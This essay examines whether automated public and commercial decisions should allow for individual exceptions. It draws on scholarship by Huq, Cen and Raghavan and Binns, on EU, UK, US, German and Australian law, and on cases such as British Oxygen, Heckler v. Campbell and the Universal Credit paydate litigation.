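Huq thinks that many pleas for human review fail whoever hears them, because lawmakers who choose a rule over a standard have already made unexpected facts irrelevant. A driver caught at sixty in a fifty zone can't argue that the road was empty, although she could if the law told her only to "drive reasonably". Laws on benefits eligibility often list the relevant facts beforehand, as a speed limit does. Huq adds that standards can come to work like rules too. After officials have applied a standard to thousands of cases, their decisions may follow sub-rules based on a predictable set of facts, and human review will then "rarely add anything of value".

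This is a strong answer to the one-dollar applicant if the legislature considered hardship cases, chose a fixed limit anyway and gave nobody the power to waive it. Her objection is then to the law itself, and no official or program at the agency can properly help her. But a statute can also set an income limit and let officials waive it for hardship. The limit then determines who ordinarily qualifies, while new reasons still matter to the waiver. And the absence of an exception doesn't prove that lawmakers meant to rule it out, since they may, like Aristotle's legislator, not have thought of the case.

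An agency that automates an income test but leaves out the waiver prevents exceptions that the law allows. Where the law provides no waiver, automation ends only the leniency of officials who used to ignore the limit, and people disagree about whether that leniency was ever legitimate.

How far Huq's remedy of better data helps depends on why a predictor fails. Cen and Raghavan list four causes:

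- **Sampling bias.** The data contain too few cases of some type, such as patients with a rare condition. Collecting more of those cases would help.
- **Model capacity.** The model is too simple for the pattern. If the true relationship is a curve, a straight line will fit some people well and others badly, however much data it is fitted to.
- **Distribution shift.** The model learned from one population and now classifies another. Their example is a tool trained on American criminal justice data and used in Britain.
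- **Partial observability.** Two kinds of people look identical in the recorded variables. A computer science department that admits graduate students on their grades and undergraduate major alone may reject an applicant who studied something else but has years of relevant work experience.

Cen and Raghavan show that adding features, the natural remedy for partial observability, can backfire. Their example is a medical model that bases its prediction for each patient on the most similar earlier patients. If the designers add a record of height and weight for every year of life, the model has more information about each patient but fewer earlier patients who resemble her.

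Possible combinations of features quickly outnumber past cases. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so with 100,000 past cases, at least nine in ten combinations have no case. Real models rely on the assumption that similar combinations lead to similar outcomes. This is another generalisation, and exceptions are the people for whom it fails. Better data can turn a common exception, such as a broken leg, into an ordinary variable, but there will always be rarer exceptions.

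### Judging a case on its own merits

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. He distinguishes individual justice from consistency and non-discrimination, and treats accommodating all three as a separate challenge. The one-dollar case shows how these aims can conflict. If one official grants the applicant the voucher on her merits and another refuses a nearly identical household, the second household has a fair complaint even if both officials considered the individual carefully.

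Huq doubts that individual treatment separates humans from machines. He quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who argues that a decision-maker can treat someone as an individual by using "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical" that is reasonably available. An algorithm could receive evidence about one person, and a human official could rely on statistics about similar people. Huq also cites Schauer's view that good human judgment often depends on sound generalisations. Applying a general measure to everyone is not always wrong. Governments require seat belts and school vaccinations on the basis of population-wide evidence, and Huq sees no obvious objection to using the same kind of evidence for individual predictions, such as those behind bail and parole decisions.

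The broken-leg example supports Huq on this point, because the sociologist who sets aside the equation is still generalising, only from more experience. No human provides individual justice if it forbids every generalisation. If it requires only openness to any relevant fact about the person, then only some humans provide it, and a machine that reads letters might too. Binns's claim is more plausible if individual justice also requires somebody to understand the person, but that brings back the disagreement over what it means to take up a reason.

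Huq makes a concession about evidence of past wrongdoing and explains it with an example based on work by the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because it looks blue. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, chance is enough to explain the owner's mistake, but the friend's needs another explanation, perhaps poor eyesight. Her belief depended on the screen's actual colour, whereas the owner would have believed the same thing whatever the colour was.

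Suppose that 90 per cent of benefit claimants with a certain pattern of bank deposits have concealed income, and that an agency penalises everyone with the pattern. The agency penalises a claimant with the pattern whether or not she concealed income, so the penalty gives her no reason to be honest. A penalty based on a payslip from an undeclared job would give her a reason, because the payslip would probably not exist if she had been honest. Huq accepts that decisions about blame lose their deterrent effect when they rest on statistics alone, even if the statistics are accurate.

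He keeps the concession small, because machines can use payslips too and most of the government tools he discusses make predictions instead of assigning blame for past events. He also says that deterrence is the state's interest, so an individual can't base her objection on it. That last point seems hasty, because the honest claimant objects to paying for something she didn't do and would object just as much if the penalty deterred nobody.

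Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, extends the objection to the predictions that Huq would allow. American courts have used tools such as COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Sabera argues that these tools infringe a right to be treated as an individual, and would still do so if they were fairer or more accurate. The argument draws on negative retributivism, the view that the state must not punish people more than they deserve. A prediction about what similar people will do is no evidence of what this person deserves. The argument is persuasive for criminal sentences, but it doesn't obviously apply to housing vouchers or loans, which nobody withholds as punishment.

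### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan also start from the individual, but they ask what a decision-maker must do before relying on a model. Under their "right to be an exception", a decision-maker may not presume that a data-driven rule suits the person being assessed. The decision-maker must take enough care to rule out the possibility that the person is an exception, and must take more care when the decision is more harmful.

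*The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making* (Cen, 2022) compares two ways of treating a hospital patient who resembles many earlier patients. Doctors could test and treat her as the average of those patients, or they could first check whether she is unusual. Most patients would get much the same care either way, but unusual patients would not.

The decider first works out how each possible outcome could harm the person. If the risk is low, a cursory look may be enough. Cen and Raghavan don't provide their own scale for harm but refer to existing ones, such as the categories in the European Union's AI Act.

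The decider then considers individualisation, meaning how much relevant information about the person the rule uses. A loan model that uses age, address and occupation is more individualised than one that uses only age and address.

Individualisation alone isn't enough, because some uncertainty remains however much the decider knows. Cen and Raghavan distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it couldn't. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature improves if the forecaster learns today's temperature, but the wind may still change overnight. A college that predicts an applicant's grades can't know whom she will befriend or whether she will take a part-time job. Their extreme case is a decision to confine a newborn for life because a model predicts that the child will commit murder. Even if the model used every fact available at birth,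 its prediction would be far too uncertain to justify such a severe harm.

Finally, the decider weighs certainty against harm. It should impose the harmful outcome only if the rule is individualised and certain enough to justify that harm, and should otherwise choose the less harmful course.

The right to be an exception differs from a right to have mistakes corrected. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would get some sentences right, but it would violate everybody's right to be an exception, because a coin toss is unsuitable for such a serious decision. A careful decision-maker can respect the right and still get a case wrong. Cen and Raghavan think the right helps people who can never prove a mistake, such as a defendant who is kept in jail and so can't show that he would have returned for trial. It also shifts the burden of proof, so a lender could no longer answer a complaint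 by saying that its model is accurate on average.

They see a special danger in scale. One employer may undervalue an unusual CV that another likes, but if many employers use the same hiring algorithm, they may all reject the same person.

Their proposal does little for the one-dollar applicant. They define an exception as a person for whom a data-driven rule is unsuitable, and they measure suitability by information and uncertainty. An income limit doesn't predict anything, and the agency knows her income to the dollar, so there is no uncertainty about her case and she has little ground for complaint under their framework. The hospitalised borrower has a much stronger claim, because her missed payments are weak evidence of how she will behave now that she is well.

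Scarcity also causes difficulty, because choosing the less harmful outcome is simple only when leniency takes few resources and does little harm to others. Cen and Raghavan would let an institution defend itself by showing that a different decision would have needed significant resources or harmed others disproportionately. The complainant could then respond with a better procedure that avoids those problems. An institution with a long waiting list would often have a good defence.

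### Software that abstains

Software could follow this advice by abstaining, which means declining to decide an uncertain case and passing it to somebody else. Suppose that a program estimates the probability *p* that an applicant is not entitled to a benefit. Let a wrongful denial count as a harm of 10, a wrongful grant as 4, and the cost and delay of sending the file to an official as 1. For simplicity, assume that the official always gets it right. The expected harms are then:

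- refuse: 10 × (1 − *p*)
- grant: 4 × *p*
- refer: 1

The program should refuse when *p* is above 0.9, grant when *p* is below 0.25, and refer everyone in between. If a refusal would make a family homeless, the agency might count a wrongful denial as 50. The program should then refuse only when *p* is above 0.98.

The calculation can include officials' mistakes. If errors and delay raise the harm of referral from 1 to 2, and the other harms keep their original values, the range for referral shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.8. If the harm of referral rises above about 2.9, the program should never refer anyone. Whether abstention is worthwhile therefore depends on how good the officials are, which argument alone can't establish.

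Huq is sceptical of a related scheme, in which people whose scores fall just on the wrong side of the threshold could appeal to a human. Undeserving people will appeal along with deserving ones, officials can't tell true stories from false ones without extra work, and every correct refusal they reverse harms someone else. In a welfare programme, the benefit may go to a person who isn't entitled to it instead of one who is.

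Automatic referral avoids part of this problem, because the program sends every uncertain file to an official, including those of people who would never have complained. But it creates a difficulty that Binns raises about uneven human judgment. If officials see only uncertain cases, only those applicants get individual consideration, and the program's errors determine which applicants they are.

Broken-leg cases are a worse problem. Meehl's equation gives 0.9 for the professor, and nothing in its inputs looks strange, so a program that abstains only when its own estimate is uncertain will often fail to refer him. It may also refuse the hospitalised borrower with high confidence. A program can detect that a case is near a threshold, or that the recorded facts form an odd combination, but it can't detect a fact that nobody has entered. In these cases the person has to be able to trigger a second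 look, whatever her score. Huq's worry about false stories then returns, though some claims are easy to check. A hospital can confirm the dates of a stay, for example, while nobody can confirm a borrower's promise to be more careful.

### A rule for every situation

Exceptions would be unnecessary if the rules were detailed enough. Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), predict that technology will make such detail possible through what they call micro-directives. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". For example, a driver might receive a speed limit specific to the road and the current weather. Each command would be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the circumstances as a standard.

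In later work, Casey and Niblett write that without such machines, the choice is between crude, rigid laws and vague ones whose context a judge fills in afterwards. A micro-directive would supply that context beforehand. The one-dollar applicant would not need to ask for an exception, because the machine would already have computed a limit for a household with her rent, children and irregular overtime.

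Somebody would still be one dollar over each of these limits, although finer rules would make the mistakes at the edge smaller on average.

Huq objects that the scheme assumes a single goal, such as efficiency. Few questions in public law involve only one goal. A housing agency may want to help the households in greatest need, avoid discouraging work, treat similar families alike and stay within its budget. A machine can't compute the right limit until somebody has decided how much each goal counts. Legislators often avoid deciding this, sometimes because they can't agree.

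Leaving a law's aims partly open can also be useful. Huq notes that it lets the law adapt over time and keeps lawmakers from fully controlling what it means, since later deciders can second-guess them. He doesn't think this requires a human in every case, because a political system can provide for revision elsewhere. A legislature could review the catalogue every year, although this would come too late for somebody who needs a home in the meantime.

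It is unclear whether more computing power favours precise rules. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* forecasts that it will give lawmakers less reason to prefer them. The main drawback of standards is that people can't be sure how a court will apply them, and this drawback shrinks as software gets better at searching past decisions and predicting new ones. On this forecast, a law could use the standard "cannot reasonably afford", and an applicant could find out in advance, with fair confidence, whether she qualifies.

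Schauer's point about unimaginable cases applies to both forecasts. A catalogue covers only the situations that its designers or its data can represent, and predictions from past decisions are weakest where no past case is similar. Casey and Niblett could reply that a modern system needn't write its commands in advance, because it could read each applicant's letter and produce a command for her alone. But a command for one person isn't a rule in Schauer's sense, since a rule has to cover a class of cases. The system would decide each case in light of the law's purpose, as Schauer's most flexible official does.

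That would transfer substantial power. Schauer regards rules largely as devices for allocating power, and a fixed income limit keeps the decision about who qualifies with the legislature. Software that may set the limit aside has the discretion that his police officer lacks. Legislators who won't trust a clerk with that discretion would need a reason to trust the software with it.

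## What the law already requires

A French law of January 1978 barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. A European directive of 1995 made this protection a right and extended it to other decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the development of these rules up to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

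Such laws show which interests lawmakers chose to protect and how, but they don't show that those choices were right. Lawmakers copy each other and bargain with employers, so a clause about "human intervention" may reflect a compromise more than a considered view of what a refused applicant is owed. The recent laws also focus on who makes a decision and what people learn about it. Older law on human officials who apply their own policies too rigidly is more useful on the question of exceptions.

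### Article 22 clause by clause

The right in the first paragraph applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment with no human involved as examples of decisions with a similarly significant effect.

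The reach of Article 22 depends largely on the word "solely". In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities said in joint guidelines that a decision still falls under the article if the human review is only a token one. They also read the article's first paragraph as a prohibition, which organisations must respect even if nobody complains. The EU Court of Justice took the same view in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. It added that a credit score produced by a company can itself be an automated decision if the lender that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A firm like Tenant Tracker might therefore come under the article in Europe, even if a landlord makes the final choice.

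The second paragraph contains the exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the third paragraph requires safeguards. At a minimum, the person must be able to have a human step in, to express a point of view and to challenge the outcome. A law that authorises automation must also contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 leaves the legislature to choose them. So a bank that automates its loans has to offer a human on request, while a state that automates a benefit by statute doesn't have to under the article's own words. This is the reverse of what Vredenburgh's argument would suggest, since she thinks people's interest weighs most against institutions that they can't avoid. (The fourth paragraph sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.)

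"Express a point of view" is the regulation's term for offering reasons. The article doesn't specify what the human must do with those reasons or mention exceptions. If the applicant who is one dollar over the limit contests her refusal, a person can confirm that $30,001 is more than $30,000 and uphold the refusal. Article 16 separately lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected, whether a program or an official used it.

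### Whether Article 22 has changed

Article 22 remains unamended, but the European Commission proposed a change on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several digital laws. The proposal would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also settle an argument about when automation is "necessary" for a contract. At present, a lender whose staff could assess a loan application has trouble claiming that software is necessary. Under the proposal, the lender could use software alone even if a human could have made the decision.

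European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected that automated decisions could become the default for jobs, credit and access to services. EDRi (2026) warned that human intervention might become a formality in practice. The national governments, which negotiate in the Council, also had doubts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that seemed to drop the restructuring.

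The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May, again describes Article 22 as a right, but it appears to keep the Commission's point about contracts. If so, a borrower would formally keep the right, but her bank could use the contract exception much more easily. She could still ask for human involvement after the decision.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still listed the GDPR changes as planned (*Digitaler Omnibus*). Article 22 has not changed, though readers may think it has because another part of the same package, which amends the EU's AI Act, is already law.

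### What an explanation must contain

The EU Court of Justice ruled on the right to receive reasons for automated decisions in Case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet gave her none. The court responsible for enforcing that finding asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

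According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automatically assesses a customer's credit must describe its procedure and principles so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the outcome. A company that pleads trade secrets must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

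The judgment requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", in a passage quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. In effect, the explanation must be faithful. The Court didn't have to settle the technical question of whether complex models can meet this requirement.

The Court treated the explanation as a means of challenging the decision. The Dutch data protection authority does the same in draft guidance, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Under the draft, an explanation is meant to let people check the data and then use their rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision. The draft distinguishes a general account of how the process works from a specific account of one person's case. The borrower who missed three payments while in hospital needs the specific account. Once she learns that the bank rejected her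 application because of those payments, she can explain that she was in hospital when she missed them.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 leaves out. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems, including many used for benefits, credit and recruitment, even if an official signs off on the decision. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (quoted in Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*). But it gives them no right to reply or to have a human review the decision.

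The start date of Article 86 is harder to determine. It was originally 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced in June that members had approved simplifying amendments, which took effect on 27 July. The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* had reported the same dates from an earlier draft. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it has arguably applied since August 2026. However, it protects only people whose case involved a high-risk system, and the rules for classifying systems are in the postponed chapter. A claimant can rely on it with confidence only from December 2027.

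American credit law entitles consumers to reasons and corrections, but it does not require human involvement. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant is entitled to the lender's specific reasons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Catherine Taylor sued under, a reporting company must reinvestigate a disputed entry free of charge, normally within 30 days. If that does not resolve the dispute, the consumer may add a short statement to her file, which the company may limit to 100 words if it helps her write it. She can give her reasons in the statement, but nobody has to act on them.

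### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced the largest penalty so far under Article 22, a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The authority's summary, in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, describes how Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while they were blocked. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers.

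Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber fundamentally disagrees with the decision and considers the amount disproportionate. Uber also says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

The fine leaves open how much human involvement would have been enough. CNIL, France's data protection authority, worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority therefore didn't have to decide whether a hurried employee clicking "approve" would count. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, quoted in the trade publication PPC Land, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", so an appeal after the account had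 been disabled would not have satisfied her.

The authority's general guidance fills some of the gap. Its consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), treats a decision as solely automated when there is no meaningful human intervention. According to PPC Land's account of the draft, assessors must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted. The final version came out in July 2025. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), on a Dutch government site, says the intervention should serve a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic.

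Under the final guidance, assessors should also consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This is the closest European data protection guidance comes to addressing Meehl's broken leg. An assessor who only rechecks the sum using the same ratings and threshold would not meet this standard. The official in Benton who looked at Taylor's ankle would easily meet it, but a Nevada referee who signs a draft after five minutes might not.

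EU legislators have since gone further than Article 22 for platform workers. A 2024 directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It also entitles workers to an explanation and lets them request a review, with a reply due within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

### Britain and two American states

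The United Kingdom, by contrast, has relaxed its rules. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions without relying on an exception, unless they use sensitive data. But they must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which writes into statute how the EU's authorities had interpreted the word "solely".

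The British change may matter less than it seems for borrowers who ask for a human, because they could already request human intervention under the old contract exception. It matters more for borrowers who don't ask, because Britain's protection mostly begins when a borrower complains. Under the EU's prohibition, a company needs a justification before it automates a refusal, whether or not the borrower complains.

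California requires human involvement before an automated decision takes effect, but only when an employer disciplines or dismisses somebody. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog essay that draws on law firms' summaries, describes the terms. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. Employers may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

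Requiring corroboration is stricter than requiring a signature, because the employer has to find support outside the system. It works best for correcting factual errors. Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker because her scanner was idle for forty minutes while she was with an injured colleague. Her records would confirm the idle time, so she would need the reviewer to learn about the colleague from somebody and find the output "incomplete" or "misleading". The law guarantees her a written notice only after the decision. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in advance about systems used in decisions about them, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Workers can't sue under SB 947. Public officials enforce it, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

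Colorado is still writing the rules for its Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. The state's Department of Law issued an interim draft on 6 October 2026. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who filed a comment on it, argues that naming a category of data isn't enough. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill imagines a job applicant who can do little with the knowledge that the employer considered her "employment information". If she learns that her record shows four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve, she can dispute the record, the way the employer applied the requirement, or the inference it drew. Thornhill also wants reviewers to have the power to change the decision, and to record during the review what they considered. Colorado may not adopt these proposals.

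### Policies that must stay open

None of these laws specifies when a reviewer should depart from a rule that the system applied correctly. British judges answered this question for human officials with the rule against fettering discretion. An authority with a statutory power to choose may adopt a policy for using that power, but may not treat the policy as removing the choice.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. A statute let the Board of Trade give grants towards new industrial equipment, but the Board's policy was to refuse them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. Lord Reid accepted that a large authority handling many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that one could call it a rule, but said the authority must still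 be willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say". British Oxygen lost because the Board had listened to the company.

Viscount Dilhorne, another of the judges, doubted that the Board should have to waste time considering applications that were bound to fail under its policy. His doubt is reasonable if the applicant only objects to the policy. It is less reasonable if she has a circumstance that the people who wrote the policy never considered, and the authority can't know which it is until somebody reads the application.

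Whether this doctrine helps the one-dollar applicant depends on who set the limit. If the legislature wrote $30,000 into the statute, the agency has no discretion to fetter. If the statute gives the agency only a general power to help households in need, and the agency chose the figure itself, it has to hear her case for an exception. It may then refuse her, as the Board refused British Oxygen. But if a program rejected every household over the limit and nobody would consider exceptions, the agency's decisions would probably be unlawful, even if the income data were accurate. British claimants have won benefit cases on related grounds.

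Australia has put the doctrine in a statute, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, which lets courts overturn a decision if an official used a discretionary power according to a policy "without regard to the merits of the particular case". In *Drake (No 2)*, a 1979 deportation case, Justice Brennan set out a presumption against exceptions and came close to defining one. He said a tribunal should ordinarily follow a minister's lawful policy, for the sake of consistency, unless this would tend to produce an unjust decision in the case at hand.

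The fettering cases require an authority to listen, but they don't address whether a machine could do so, because the question didn't arise in the 1970s. A language model that read every letter and had the power to waive the limit might comply in substance. Other Australian cases suggest an obstacle. In *Tickner v Chapman* the statute required the minister's own consideration, and in *Pintarich* (2018) the Federal Court went further. The tax office had sent Mr Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum as settling his debt, including interest. The majority held that the letter wasn't a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The requirement of a human mind therefore worked against the taxpayer, since it meant the tax office wasn't bound by its own letter.

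### The disability grid

American law allows more use of fixed rules. *Heckler v. Campbell*, a 1983 Supreme Court case, concerned a table the federal government had introduced for disability benefits, usually known as "the grid". Officials first assess a claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience. The grid then determines, for each combination, whether enough jobs exist that the claimant could do. Before the grid, a vocational expert testified about this at each hearing, and experts could disagree about similar claimants.

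Carmen Campbell had worked as a hotel maid until a back condition and high blood pressure stopped her. An administrative law judge found that she could still do light work, and the grid classified her as "not disabled". An appeals court said the government had to name particular jobs she could do. The Supreme Court sided with the government. It held that although the statute called for individual hearings, an agency may use a general rule to settle, once, questions that are the same for everybody, such as what jobs exist in the national economy.

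The judgment supports Huq's view that lawmakers and agencies can make some facts irrelevant in advance. It also depended on claimants being able to present evidence about their own abilities and to argue that the grid didn't fit them. Under the regulations, judges could not apply the grid where it failed to describe a claimant's particular limitations. The Court noted that earlier cases had approved general rules under schemes that also let applicants show why a rule shouldn't apply to them.

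The regulations even address the one-dollar problem as it arises with age. The grid divides claimants into age bands, and moving into an older band can turn a refusal into an award. Officials may not apply the bands mechanically in borderline situations. If a claimant is within a few days to a few months of the older band, and using it would change the result, they must consider using it after looking at her case as a whole. Because "a few months" has no exact limit, nobody misses it by a single day, although a claimant can still fall just outside it.

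Any computer can apply the grid. The harder part is deciding what a claimant can still lift and whether the grid describes her, and under *Heckler*, a person still decides both at a hearing. The case therefore supports automating the last step of a decision, but does not directly support automating the hearing.

### Germany's free-text field

Germany tries to sort decisions by whether they need judgment. Section 35a of its general Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, permits a fully automated administrative act on two conditions. A legal provision must allow it, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. (A margin of assessment is an area, such as the marking of an exam, where courts largely defer to the official's evaluation.)

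The distinction in section 35a resembles the one between rules and standards but doesn't match it. German courts review many vague legal terms in full and leave officials no margin in applying them. The wording of section 35a doesn't cover such standards, even though applying them takes plenty of judgment.

The tax code uses a different test. Under section 155(4), tax offices may assess a return entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Section 150(7) requires tax offices to provide a field on any return that software alone might assess, where taxpayers can enter whatever they believe calls for an official's attention. An entry in this field is one reason for an official to handle the case.

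The field solves a problem that software can't solve if it abstains only when its own estimate is uncertain. A program can't detect a fact that nobody has entered, but here the taxpayer can indicate that such a fact exists. The program only has to check whether the field is empty, without interpreting the message. The taxpayer can also do this before the decision, on a form she is already filling in, so she doesn't have to lose first and then find out how to appeal.

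The taxpayer can use the field to make a correction, such as explaining an unusual expense, or to ask for an exception. The official can grant an exception because section 163 lets tax offices set a lower tax if collecting the full amount would be inequitable in the individual case. Without a similar power, an official who read the one-dollar applicant's explanation would still have to refuse her.

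The code also requires tax offices that use automated risk screening to pick some returns at random for officials to check, because if checks relied on taxpayers alone, honest taxpayers would stay silent and nobody would examine the dishonest ones. The field has a drawback too, since anyone can fill it with trivia and each remark may take up an official's time.

### Where each model puts the human

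| Model | Example | When a human comes in | Room for an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human for everyone | EU directive on platform work; California's SB 947 for dismissals | Before the decision takes effect | Depends on the reviewer's powers |
| A human on request | UK Articles 22A to 22D; Article 22(3) of the GDPR | Usually after a refusal | Depends on the reviewer's powers |
| Automation only where no judgment is needed | Section 35a in Germany | Whenever the law gives the authority discretion | Kept for officials, where the law provides it |
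| Automation until somebody objects in advance | The German tax return | Before the decision, if the taxpayer writes in the field | Through the equity provision |

Involving a person in every decision protects people who would never complain, but it takes staff time on every file. It also tempts organisations to have someone sign off with little review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that simply adding a human doesn't ensure better outcomes, and that organisations shouldn't use one to deflect accountability.

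Offering human intervention only on request costs less but depends on people knowing they can ask. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had this right, PPC Land reports. The refused applicants who most need it may well be among them, although the survey as reported doesn't show whether they are.

Germany's section 35a avoids both difficulties, since nobody has to ask and officials see only the cases where they have a choice. Its weakness is that the legislature decides how many such cases exist. A government that wants to automate a housing benefit can replace "may waive the limit in cases of hardship" with a fixed figure. The decision then requires no judgment, so software may make it. The authority has complied with section 35a, but the one-dollar applicant can no longer get an exception.

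## Court cases and inquiries where no exception was made

Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, uses fixed rules that are easy to automate. Each month a program takes a claimant's earnings from tax records, calculates her award and pays it, usually with no official involved. In 2020 and 2021 the Court of Appeal in London heard cases from two groups of claimants who had lost money because their paydays clashed with the benefit's monthly cycle. Both groups argued that it was irrational for the regulations to make no exception for them, but only one group won.

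### Two wages in one month

Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day. She claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, so each of her monthly "assessment periods" ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. The program counted wages in the period when they arrived. A parent in her position could earn a "work allowance" of £192 a month without reducing her award. The program deducted 63 per cent of anything above that.

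When the last day of the month fell on a weekend or bank holiday, the wage came early. One period could then contain two wages and the next none. The dates below come from the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), and the deductions follow from Johnson's wage and allowance.

| Assessment period in 2018 | Wages arrived | Earnings counted | Deduction |
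|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 27 February | 31 January | £472 | £176 |
| 28 February to 30 March | 28 February and 29 March | £944 | £474 |
| 31 March to 29 April | None | £0 | £0 |
| 30 April to 30 May | 30 April | £472 | £176 |

The deductions come to about £827. They would have been £706 if the program had counted one wage in each period. The £121 difference is 63 per cent of the allowance that Johnson couldn't use in April, when she had no wage to set it against. This happened four times in 2018, so she lost about £484 that year.

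The swings from month to month also caused harm. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and relied on a food bank. Claire Woods was reluctant to take a promotion and later chose less skilled jobs because their paydays were safer, although the benefit is meant to encourage people to advance at work.

The regulations let officials correct an employer's information if it was wrong, but here it was right. The women needed an exception, and no official had the power to grant one. (The fettering doctrine couldn't help them, because there was no discretion to fetter.)

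A lower court had solved the problem by reading the regulations loosely, so that a wage could count in the month it was for. Lady Justice Rose rejected that reading, partly because the regulations were meant to produce sums that a computer could do without human judgment. She then asked whether it was irrational to leave the problem unsolved. The government's lawyer accepted that the effect was arbitrary and that no policy required it, but argued that the rules needed to be clear and that an automated system was difficult to change.

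The department's witnesses said that the system had already cost £1.3 billion and that this change would mean rebuilding the part that calculates awards, for at least £7.35 million. Correcting a case by hand, they said, would take about an hour and a half and risk more mistakes. Rose didn't accept that a rebuild was necessary. Bank holidays are known years ahead, so a program could spot two similar wages around a non-banking day and move the second into the next period. The department had also amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer".

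The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants. The £7.35 million expense works out at about £86 per claimant, less than the value of a single lost allowance. The court didn't make this calculation, and both figures are rough, but the result suggests why the expense was a weak defence. Correcting 85,000 cases by hand would have taken about 127,500 hours, so a change to the software served these claimants better than a human decision would have.

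The three judges agreed that no reasonable minister would have refused to fix the problem. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, the legal scholar Jed Meers describes the case as a collision between automated processes and claimants' lives. On the court's reading, however, the software did exactly what the regulations required.

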